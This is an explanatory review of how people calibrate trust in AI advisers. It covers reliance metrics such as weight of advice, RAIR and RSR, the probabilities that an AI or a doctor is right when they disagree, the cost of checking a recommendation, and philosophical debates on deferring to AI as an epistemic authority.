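# How much weight decision-makers give to AI advice, and why reputation, polish and other indirect signals mislead them

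## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Doctors, judges, loan officers and other professionals increasingly work with an AI adviser, a system that gives a recommendation to the person who makes the final decision. Few of them can check how the system reached its recommendation, so they must decide for themselves how much to follow it. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study how people make this choice and how they get it wrong, by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. Much of their vocabulary comes from older research on pilots and factory operators.

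A doctor examines a scan and concludes that a lump is harmless. An AI adviser classifies the same lump as cancer, and the doctor has to enter one diagnosis in the file. The adviser's *reliability* is how often it is right on a stated kind of case under stated conditions, such as small lumps scanned with this hospital's machines. The doctor's *trust* is the attitude of expecting the adviser to be right and being willing to depend on it. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning whether and how far the doctor acts on the advice.

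*Over-reliance* means following wrong advice, as when the doctor changes the diagnosis to cancer and the lump is harmless. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice, as when the doctor keeps to the first opinion and the lump is cancer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse version of over-reliance, in which a physician who would have found a cancer without help misses it because the AI's advice was wrong. Both labels depend on how the case turned out, so a doctor who decides sensibly can still over-rely in this sense.

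Two other terms describe habits rather than single decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

*Direct evidence*, a record of how often this adviser has been right on scans like this one, would help the doctor most. Often nobody at the hospital has such a record, so the doctor falls back on *indirect signals*, observable features from which people infer reliability without measuring it, such as the developer's name, the look of the screen, confident wording or a list of citations. A signal's *validity* is how closely it is related to reliability, and its *use* is how strongly people's trust responds to it. Signals can mislead people when validity and use don't match, for example when people's trust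 responds strongly to a signal that is barely related to reliability.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability across systems, tasks and cases.

### From autopilots to AI advisers

Automation researchers were writing about the calibration of trust by the late 1980s, but the usual reference is *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by the engineers Lee and See. It begins with pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* also failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Engineers already called these failures "misuse" and "disuse", which correspond roughly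 to over-reliance and under-reliance.

Lee and See treated trust as one cause of both. When a machine is too complex for its operator to understand fully, the operator falls back on trust to decide whether to use it. They separated several ways trust can fail to fit the machine. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A doctor who trusts a tool that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A program may read chest scans well and bone scans badly, or lose accuracy when the hospital replaces its scanner, and a doctor whose trust is highly specific adjusts it to these differences.

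At the finest level, trust is calibrated case by case, which requires more than an overall accuracy figure. A credit-scoring model might be right only half the time, no better than a coin flip. But if an explanation shows that it is usually right about one group of applicants and usually wrong about another, a loan officer can rely on it for the first group. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use a similar example in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* to argue that to trust a model's correctness, users need to know what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

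Calibrated trust requires more than a match between trust and reliability, because the two can match by luck. Suppose the doctor expects the adviser to be right nine times in ten because its screens look expensive, and it happens to be right that often. If a software update then cuts its reliability to seven in ten without changing the screens, the doctor will still expect it to be right nine times in ten.

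For this reason Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the system's performance would change the trust. Their example is a polished interface. A developer with a large budget tends to produce both a better model and a better interface, so the two go together across products. But damaging the model would leave the interface unchanged, and a user whose trust depends on the interface would not notice. Trust in a good system can therefore be unwarranted, in which case the user avoids harm only because the system happens to be good. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) adopts the same causal condition and applies it to distrust as well, so a doctor who ignores a good system for reasons unrelated to its performance has also made a mistake.

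The definition also suggests an experiment to test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted. Researchers measure trust, change the system's real quality by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. A single survey, however carefully worded, cannot show this.

Indirect signals can still be a reasonable basis for trust. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a patient may reasonably trust a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, or who graduated from an institute that examines its students rigorously, since real ability helps to produce both. These signals would be weaker if the doctor lacked ability, but an AI system can have a polished interface regardless of how good its advice is.

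Researchers disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) draws on organisational psychologists who treat them as separate dimensions, so that a person can expect real benefits from a partner and still watch for harm, as in "trust but verify". The usual view treats distrust as low trust and corrects over-reliance by lowering trust. Visser and colleagues point out that this would reduce reliance on good advice along with bad. They concede that direct tests of the two-dimensional view are scarce, but their objection does not depend on that view, because a doctor who follows fewer recommendations across the board does not become better at spotting the wrong ones.

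### First answer, advice, final answer

A doctor's agreement with an AI adviser is weak evidence that the doctor relied on it, because the doctor may already have held the same view. Researchers therefore borrow the judge-advisor experiment from the study of human advice. The participant, as judge, works through a case alone and gives a first answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without the first answer, nobody can separate reliance on the advice from an outcome that would have occurred anyway.

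When the answers are numbers, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a hospital manager estimates that a ward will need 40 beds, an AI adviser predicts 60, and the manager settles on 55, the manager has moved 15 beds of the 20-bed gap towards the advice. The weight given to the advice is therefore 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, 0.5 means splitting the difference, and 1 means adopting the advice in full. The weight is above 1 when someone overshoots the advice and below 0 when they move away from it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, and researchers can't use the case to measure reliance.

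The weight measures how far the manager moved toward the advice, not whether the move helped. If the ward turns out to need 60 beds, the manager has cut an error of 20 to an error of 5. If it needs 40, the manager has turned a perfect estimate into an error of 15. The weight is 0.75 in both cases. How much weight the manager should have given the advice depends on how reliable the adviser is compared with the manager.

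In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that when people are asked for an answer before they see the advice, they may anchor on that answer, which would make them look more stubborn than they are in ordinary work. In many workplaces, the recommendation is also on the screen from the start, and nobody records an unaided opinion. They therefore analyse the "concurrent set-up", in which the case and the advice arrive together. But the researcher then sees only the final decision and cannot tell whether the advice changed the person's mind or the person would have agreed with it anyway. In 2022, Tejeda and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a statistical model that infers people's reliance without asking for a first answer.

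### Two rates and 200 cases

For yes-or-no decisions and other choices from a short list, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that measure the two kinds of success separately.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both are percentages. A low RAIR means under-reliance on the AI, and a low RSR means over-reliance. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer there could reflect either source.

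An invented example shows how to use the pair. A doctor and an AI adviser judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 120 cases, only the AI in 40, only the doctor in 20, and neither in 20. The doctor alone would get 140 right, and the AI alone would get 160. The table compares three ways of using the advice.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Always follows the AI | Accepts half the useful corrections, resists every wrong one | Perfect discrimination |
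|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 120 right | 120 right | 120 right |
| Only the AI | 40 | 40 right | 20 right | 40 right |
| Only the doctor | 20 | 0 right | 20 right | 20 right |
| Neither | 20 | 0 right | 0 right | 0 right |
| Total right | 200 | 160 | 160 | 180 |
| RAIR | | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| RSR | | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The doctor who always follows the AI and the doctor who follows it selectively both get 160 right, or 80%, so accuracy alone doesn't show how people rely on the AI. In this example, the total right is 120 + 40 × RAIR + 20 × RSR, and many other combinations also give 160, such as a RAIR of 75% with an RSR of 50%.

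Even when two doctors have the same score, the way they use the AI's advice matters as soon as anything changes. Suppose an update makes the AI wrong in 30 of the 120 cases that both used to get right. The doctor who always follows it falls from 160 to 130. The doctor who resists every wrong correction still gets 160, provided that skill carries over to the new errors. A hospital that had tracked only accuracy would not have known that the doctor who always follows the AI was providing no check on it. The choosy doctor also has a weakness, because she turns down 20 useful corrections, but that needs a quite different remedy.

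Even 180 is short of 200, because in 20 cases the doctor and the AI both start out wrong and, with only two possible answers, give the same wrong one. Real performance will usually be well below 180. Schemmer and colleagues regard 100% on both rates as a theoretical goal, since some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. Their more practical standard for "appropriate reliance" is that the person with advice must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither of the doctors with 160 meets that standard.

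Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how the share of AI recommendations a person follows limits the accuracy of the final decisions. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no cases and a person follows 7 of its 10 recommendations, final accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which ones the person follows. A person who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones can expect at best to match the AI, and only by following every recommendation. To beat the AI, a person must follow a share of its recommendations greater than twice its accuracy minus 100%. This threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time, so a more accurate AI leaves less room for useful disagreement.

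They also describe two hypothetical changes to such a system, each of which raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow 30% of recommendations instead of 50%, and choose which to follow as well as possible. With the second, they follow 90%, and every recommendation they still reject is correct. Accuracy figures alone would make the two changes look equally good.

### Rival measures

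Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it by behaviour. The most common measure was accuracy, used in 16 of them. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only 8 reported under-reliance; 10 used relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 used relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 reported how often they switched to its answer after disagreeing, but neither of these two measures accounts for whether the AI was right.

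The list draws on three schemes for classifying the same events. In the simplest successful case, a person starts out wrong, receives correct advice and adopts it. The scheme that Raees and Papangelis call traditional, which considers only the advice and the final answer, classifies this as "appropriate reliance". The scheme behind RAIR and RSR classifies it as "correct AI reliance". A third scheme, which Cabitza and colleagues built to study how far technology dominates its users, classifies it as "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing over-reliance across papers without checking the scheme can therefore mean comparing opposite outcomes.

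The verdict on the same set of decisions also depends on the scheme. Under the traditional scheme, the choosy doctor who got 160 of the 200 decisions right over-relies in the 20 cases where both doctor and AI were wrong, although the AI did not change the doctor's mind in any of them. Under the RAIR and RSR scheme, the doctor never over-relies and under-relies 20 times. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the terms to totals instead, defining over-reliance as following a larger share of recommendations than the share that is correct. The doctor agrees with 160 of the 200 recommendations, and 160 are correct, so by this definition the doctor neither over-relies nor under-relies.

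A subtler problem lies in how many experimenters define appropriate reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) remarks that the literature does not define the term well, and gives a common definition in which people agree with the AI when it is correct and disagree when it is incorrect. In a yes-or-no task, those are the only two ways to get the right answer, so a score built on this definition measures only accuracy. It rises whenever people follow a mostly reliable adviser more often, whether or not they have become better at telling good advice from bad.

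*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar result in an experiment that compared AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against interpreting the gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

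RAIR and RSR avoid that problem, but they use fewer cases. In the 200-case example, only 60 cases count towards either rate, and only 20 of those count towards RSR. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper on people's illusions about their own competence, reports both rates alongside simpler measures, including accuracy in cases of initial disagreement. The two doctors with 160 both score 40 out of 60 on that measure, so restricting accuracy to disagreements still does not distinguish them.

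A measurement of reliance depends as much on who takes part as on the formula. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated AI. Many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The measured rates of over-reliance are therefore weak evidence of how a radiologist behaves with a real patient.

All these measures also require a known correct answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this is a problem for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, take the objection further with the example of a hiker in fog with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path,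 but the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The advice was accurate and the hiker was right to trust it, but the length of the path was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accept calibrated trust as a goal for well-defined problems but reject it as a general standard for decisions with AI. That seems right, and it limits what RAIR or RSR can establish. These measures suit a diagnosis that a laboratory later confirms far better than a choice between treatments that depends on what the patient values.

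### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

The easiest way to study trust is to ask people about it. Participants rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy", usually on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings are a poor guide to what people will do, though researchers have often used them that way.

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. RAIR was about 30% without the highlighted words and 39% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR stayed close to 70%. Average trust ratings were nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40, so the questionnaire did not reflect the difference in RAIR.

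Other work finds a loose link between people's statements about relying on an AI system and how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425, so the statements account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour (r²).

People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their reliance on it would suggest. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review studies in which people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or see the risks as high. They also report a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

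The content of the questionnaires is part of the explanation. Everett and colleagues found that many scales mix statements about performance ("The system is reliable") with statements about morality ("The system has integrity"). The hotel-review experiment included the statement "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". A person could reasonably disagree with that statement and still accept the AI's opinion of a review.

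Trust is also only one influence on whether people act on advice. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. In a 1994 study by Lee and Moray, operators left automation off when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. Two doctors with the same trust score can therefore treat the same recommendation differently because one is more confident in their initial diagnosis. Pressure can instead lead people to follow advice they doubt, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. A bank customer may doubt a human adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

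Finally, a rating at the end of an experiment covers the whole system, but people decide whether to rely on it case by case. A doctor with well-calibrated trust would follow the adviser on some scans and overrule it on others. Only a record of each decision, not the doctor's overall rating, would show whether those were the right scans to follow or overrule.

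## How much weight a recommendation deserves

When a doctor thinks a lump is harmless and an AI adviser classifies it as cancer, how much the doctor should trust the AI depends on how likely it is to be right in such a disagreement. For a yes-or-no question, a short calculation gives that likelihood if we know how often each is right on cases of this type.

### The odds in a disagreement

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and the doctor 75%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the lumps that the doctor gets wrong than on any others. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all cases, and the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%. The share of disagreements in which the AI is right is therefore

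0.2125 ÷ (0.2125 + 0.1125) ≈ 65%

In 400 cases the AI and the doctor would disagree 130 times, and the AI would be right in 85 of those, or about 65%. That is well below the AI's overall accuracy of 85% because the doctor is usually right too, so the doctor's disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer.

Now suppose that the AI is right only 60% of the time on this type of case, perhaps because the lump is very small. The odds become (0.60 × 0.25) to (0.40 × 0.75), or 0.15 to 0.30, and the AI is right in only 33% of disagreements. If their errors are independent, the AI is more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever it is more accurate than the doctor on that type of case, which can't be determined from its overall accuracy of 85%.

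The 65% is also an average over two kinds of disagreement. Say 30% of lumps are cancerous, and the doctor and the AI are each as accurate on cancerous lumps as on harmless ones. If the AI's answer is "cancer" and the doctor's is "harmless", the AI is right only 45% of the time. If the answers are the other way round, it is right 82% of the time. Harmless lumps are more common, so there are more opportunities for a false alarm.

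### Shared errors and private information

The errors of an AI and the person it advises are often not independent. An AI that learned from doctors' past diagnoses may have learned to repeat their mistakes, and a blurred scan can mislead both the AI and the doctor.

In the 400 cases, the AI is wrong 60 times and the doctor 100 times. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 15 cases. If both are instead wrong in 45, the AI alone is wrong in 15 and the doctor alone in 55, so the AI is right in 55 of their 70 disagreements, or 79%. Shared errors strengthen the case for following the AI in a disagreement, since the doctor catches fewer of its mistakes. But they also make agreement less reassuring, because an answer that both give is right 86% of the time with this much overlap, compared with 94% when errors are independent.

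Private information makes the doctor more likely to be right when they disagree with the AI. The AI has only the scan, while the doctor may know that the lump has not changed in twenty years. If the doctor is right 95% of the time with information like this, and the AI is still right 85% of the time, the AI is right in only 23% of their disagreements. But the doctor should be careful not to count a shadow on the scan as private information, because the AI had the same image.

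Following whichever party is most confident can produce worse decisions than any of the parties would make alone, even when everyone's confidence is honest. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assumed that each party states a calibrated probability, so that of all the cases to which a party gives a 90% chance of cancer, 90% are cancer. A fixed rule for turning these probabilities into a yes or no is guaranteed never to do worse than the least accurate party only if it essentially always follows the same party, with an exception for cases where another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote can therefore also do worse than everyone involved.

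For example, in an invented set of 225 cases, the doctor and the AI are each 90% sure in 100 cases and right in 90 of them, and 80% sure in the other 125 and right in 100 of them.

| Cases | Number | Doctor right | AI right | Following the more confident right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, one 90% sure and the other 80% | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| They disagree, doctor 90% sure and AI 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
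| They disagree, AI 90% sure and doctor 80% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| They agree, both 80% sure | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 225 | 190 | 190 | 180 |

The doctor is right in 90 of the 100 cases where they are 90% sure, so their confidence is well calibrated. But the doctor is wrong in all 10 of those cases where the AI disagrees. Calibration is measured for each party separately, so it doesn't show how their errors are related.

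Peng and colleagues proved that every such rule fails in some situation, but their theorem doesn't show how often hospitals face one. They found that other methods for combining opinions succeed because either the errors are independent or someone has data on how the parties' answers and the outcomes are related. Nobody can guarantee that a doctor's errors are independent of an AI's, so a hospital that wants to combine their opinions safely needs a record of both first answers and the eventual outcome.

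### When a check is worth its cost

The doctor also has to decide whether to check the answer before acting on it, for instance by ordering another test. Suppose an undetected error costs 10,000 dollars on average, and a check costs 200 dollars and catches 80% of errors. The average saving from a check is then

error rate × 0.8 × 10,000

Each check costs 200 dollars, which is worth spending only if the AI is wrong in more than 2.5% of cases. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves 400 dollars on average, but at 2% it saves only 160.

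A small misjudgement of an AI system's reliability can lead to the wrong decision about whether to check its advice. Most people would call a system very reliable whether it is right 95% or 98% of the time. But a hospital that mistakes a 95% system for a 98% one stops making checks that are worth 200 dollars each after costs, and a hospital that makes the opposite mistake wastes 40 dollars on every check.

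The value of checking a recommendation depends on the chance of error in the case at hand. In the first example above, when the doctor follows the AI after a disagreement, the chance of error is about 35% and a check saves almost $2,800. When they agree and their errors are independent, a check saves about $440. With the shared errors described earlier, it saves about $1,090, so agreement needs more checking when both parties tend to make the same errors than when their errors are independent.

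A check can be prone to the same errors as the recommendation. If a colleague looks at the same blurred scan and catches only 30% of errors, the saving at a 5% error rate falls to 150 dollars, which no longer covers the cost of the check.

A recommendation can also justify action when it is probably wrong. If the AI is right in only 33% of its disagreements with the doctor, the doctor's diagnosis of "harmless" is still more likely to be correct, but a one-in-three chance of a missed cancer is ample reason for a biopsy.

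### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers have a related dispute, which began with human experts. They call a source an *epistemic authority* if it is so much better placed than you to judge some subject that its view deserves special weight. *Deference* means adopting the authority's conclusion because the authority gave it. According to *preemptionism*, which Linda Zagzebski defended in a 2012 book, an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons for and against a belief. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates a version of this view for AI systems in order to criticise it.

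The main support for preemptionism is the track-record argument, which Lange takes from Zagzebski and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. If a source reliably outperforms you, you will be right most often by simply adopting its verdicts. If you also give your own reasons some weight, you will sometimes reject a verdict, usually a correct one.

The arithmetic supports this argument when the doctor knows nothing that distinguishes one case from another. A doctor who follows the AI in all 400 cases gets 340 right, or 85%. One who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 320 right, or 80%. The theorem of Peng and colleagues also supports the preemptionist here, because the only safe rule for someone who doesn't know how the errors combine is to follow one party.

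On the rival *total-evidence view*, the authority's verdict is one reason, possibly a very strong one, to weigh with your own. This view does better when the doctor can recognize the kinds of cases where the AI is less accurate than she is. Suppose 80 of the 400 lumps are very small, and the AI gets only 48 of them right while the doctor gets 60. The AI does better on the rest, so it still gets 340 right overall. A doctor who follows the AI except on very small lumps gets 352 right, or 88%.

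Those 12 extra correct answers depend on choosing the right cases. A doctor who instead overrules the AI on 80 of the larger lumps gets only 327 right, fewer than by following it every time. So the total-evidence view gives better results only for people who can recognise where the authority is weak, and many people who overrule an adviser may wrongly believe they can.

A preemptionist can accept the example and reply that the AI was never an authority on very small lumps. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, which assumes preemptionism, stresses that authority has a fine-grained scope, which makes it harder for laypeople to identify. If preemptionists draw the boundaries finely enough, they will give the doctor the same advice as defenders of the total-evidence view would. Both sides then need to know how accurate the AI is on each type of case.

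An AI may recommend something that looks absurd, such as a dose a hundred times the usual one. *Preemptive Authority* sets out the total-evidence response, which is that when an expert's verdict is obviously false, it may be more rational to doubt the expert than to defer. This resembles the exception in the theorem of Peng and colleagues, who suggest giving one party the main responsibility for decisions and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes. The exception is narrow, and being 95% sure is not enough to meet it, because people who are 95% sure may be wrong much more often in the cases where a good adviser disagrees with them.

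### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange raises three objections to preemptionism about AI. First, an AI with an impressive record can look infallible, so users may assume it has already considered everything they know. Second, an AI that shapes what people read and believe can make its own errors hard to notice, since it doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. Third, a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an AI's unexplained verdict has no grounds left for questioning it.

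In place of preemptionism, Lange proposes that people defer to an AI authority by default, but withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

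Each condition changes the calculation. Outside its validated area, the AI may be right 60% of the time rather than 85%, or its accuracy may be unknown. Evidence of bias also lowers the figure. If a second AI is equally reliable, makes independent errors and disagrees with the first, their recommendations cancel out and the doctor is left with their own 75%. Independent reasons are the private information that reduced the AI's chance of being right to 23%.

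But the conditions don't specify how much evidence is enough for the doctor. An AI that keeps making the same mistake on small lumps might still be right on 80% of them. A doctor who is right on 75% should check more often, but has no reason to prefer their own verdict.

Lange calls this a total-evidence view, though it works like preemptionism with a list of exceptions. When none of the four conditions holds, the user defers regardless of their own reasons for or against the conclusion. That seems a strength, because a doctor who weighed every case from scratch would often overrule a better adviser. It also means the two camps differ less in practice than their definitions suggest.

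Lange claims that professionals would keep their skills under the proposal, because they have to stay alert to the four conditions. On the small lumps, the doctor gets 60 of the 80 right, 12 more than the AI. If years of deference reduced the doctor's score to 48, overruling the AI would gain nothing.

Lange concedes that few current systems easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its area, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to detect when one of the conditions applies. Narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation come closest. Greater capability alone doesn't solve the problem, because these requirements also concern the evidence users have about a system.

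### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reject the assumption behind this debate. In *Experts or Authorities?*, they argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They think a person who uses an AI properly can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. The paper still allows AI systems themselves "weak authority in certain contexts", according to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

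The philosopher Rico Hauswald proposed in 2025 redefining authority instead. On his functional account, people defer to an AI when they treat its outputs as signs of the truth reliable enough to justify believing them. The AI needs no beliefs or understanding of its own. Marchal, Chan and colleagues similarly hold in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that an AI that reliably tracks the truth can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth. They work at Google, which develops such systems.

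Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects to Hauswald's account on two grounds. He argues that large language models are "bullshit machines", a term philosophers use for sources that are indifferent to truth, and that they cannot take responsibility for their outputs. Hauswald's reply, published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks in its title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". A source can be indifferent to truth and still be reliable, as a thermometer is when its reading gives strong evidence of a fever. If a language model's answers are unreliable, that is reason enough to give them little weight, whether or not the model is indifferent to truth.

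*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) makes a stronger form of the objection about responsibility, arguing that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong as a claim about evidence, since a system that is right 85% of the time doesn't become less accurate when nobody vouches for it. But the doctor has to rely on some source for the 85% figure, and has less reason to believe it if no person or company answers for it.

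Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, base their objection on how medicine justifies its claims. They argue that medicine looks for causes as well as accurate correlations, so medical AI should remain one tool among many, under the authority of medical practice. Their distinction matters most when conditions change. If a new scanner makes a correlation unreliable, a doctor who understands the disease may be able to see why.

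In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) hold that an AI can be a source of epistemic authority without being an expert, though this dispute tends to merge the two questions. They also hold that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

The functional account seems right for deciding how much weight to give a recommendation. The disagreement calculation uses only how often each party is right and how their errors overlap, and doesn't include understanding. Understanding and responsibility still matter to the doctor indirectly, because they affect whether those figures will hold for the next patient and whether anyone will notice if they don't.

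### When no answer is known to be correct

Like the measures of reliance, all these calculations need a known correct answer, but some choices have none. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, suggest examining how well a recommendation holds up when the question changes slightly. They define a recommendation's *epistemic warrant* as the range of situations over which it has support. This is a property of a single recommendation, unlike the warranted trust of Jacovi and colleagues, which is an attitude to a system.

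Their method applies to choices between two options. It puts the question to a language model repeatedly and in altered forms, and records whether the preferred option changes. The first test the recommendation fails determines its category.

| Test | Example | Category if the preference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Ask ten more times | No warrant |
| Rephrase it without changing the decision | Swap the order of the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
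| Make it narrower | Ask about HR managers instead of managers | Conditional warrant |
| Make it broader or move to a related case | Ask about employees, or HR employees | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four tests has strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the method on seven language models, using 100 everyday and professional questions with no readily verifiable answer. The most stable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no warrant for 25 of its 100 recommendations, and the least stable, Llama 3.1 8B, had none for 81. The models' stated confidence was an imperfect guide. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat venue, yet their preferences changed both when the question was repeated and when it was rephrased. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian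 is more useful to learn, but its recommendation passed every test.

To test whether the categories mean anything, Vardi and Sedoc also put the 100 questions to people, about 21 per question. For six of the models, people agreed with one another more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was not statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers or outside experts sorted 40 questions into the four categories in advance. The models' results matched the intended category exactly in 30% to 60% of cases.

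Agreement among people is a weak substitute for correctness, since many people can share a prejudice. A model with a consistent bias could also pass every test. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that model error can distort the results, and that any finite set of questions may leave out the one that would change the answer. Passing the tests is therefore limited evidence for a recommendation.

Failing these checks is more informative than passing them. If a model's choice between two treatments changes when the doctor swaps their order, the recommendation gives the doctor no reason to change their mind, although the change may be a sign that the treatments are closely matched. If the choice changes only for patients over 75, whether the recommendation deserves weight depends on the patient's age, which the doctor needs to consider before relying on it.

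## Why people use indirect signals, and when the signals fail

A doctor deciding whether to believe an AI adviser has much the same problem as a patient deciding whether to believe a doctor. People who need an expert usually lack the knowledge to check the expert's answer. Philosophers have discussed this problem since Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

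The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that laypeople's trust in experts is bound to be "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed. A patient may not know the doctor's reasons for a diagnosis, but can still have reasons to think that the doctor has good ones. Goldman lists five sources of such evidence for a layperson faced with two experts who disagree:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
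- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Seger (2022), in *Experts & AI systems, explanation & trust*, models the relationship between AI systems and their users on the one between experts and novices. In both, one party reaches conclusions in ways the other can't reproduce and sometimes can't understand. Seger suggests that explaining how novices can justifiably believe experts would help explain how users can justifiably believe AI systems. The comparison works better for some of Goldman's five sources than for others.

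### Arguments, credentials, interests and records

Laypeople can't check most of the premises in an expert's argument, or judge how strongly they support the conclusion. In Seger's example, a physician explains to a patient why a cancer treatment uses particular doses at particular times. If the explanation is detailed enough to be strong evidence for the treatment, the patient probably lacks the expertise to recognise that. An AI system's explanation of its own output can fail in the same way.

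Goldman thinks laypeople can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttals in return, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Speed and smoothness are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have "stylistic polish" without superior knowledge. They are weaker still in a chatbot, which can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not it is right. A doctor is better placed than a patient to judge the chatbot's answer, because if it mentions an irregular edge on the lump, the doctor can check the scan.

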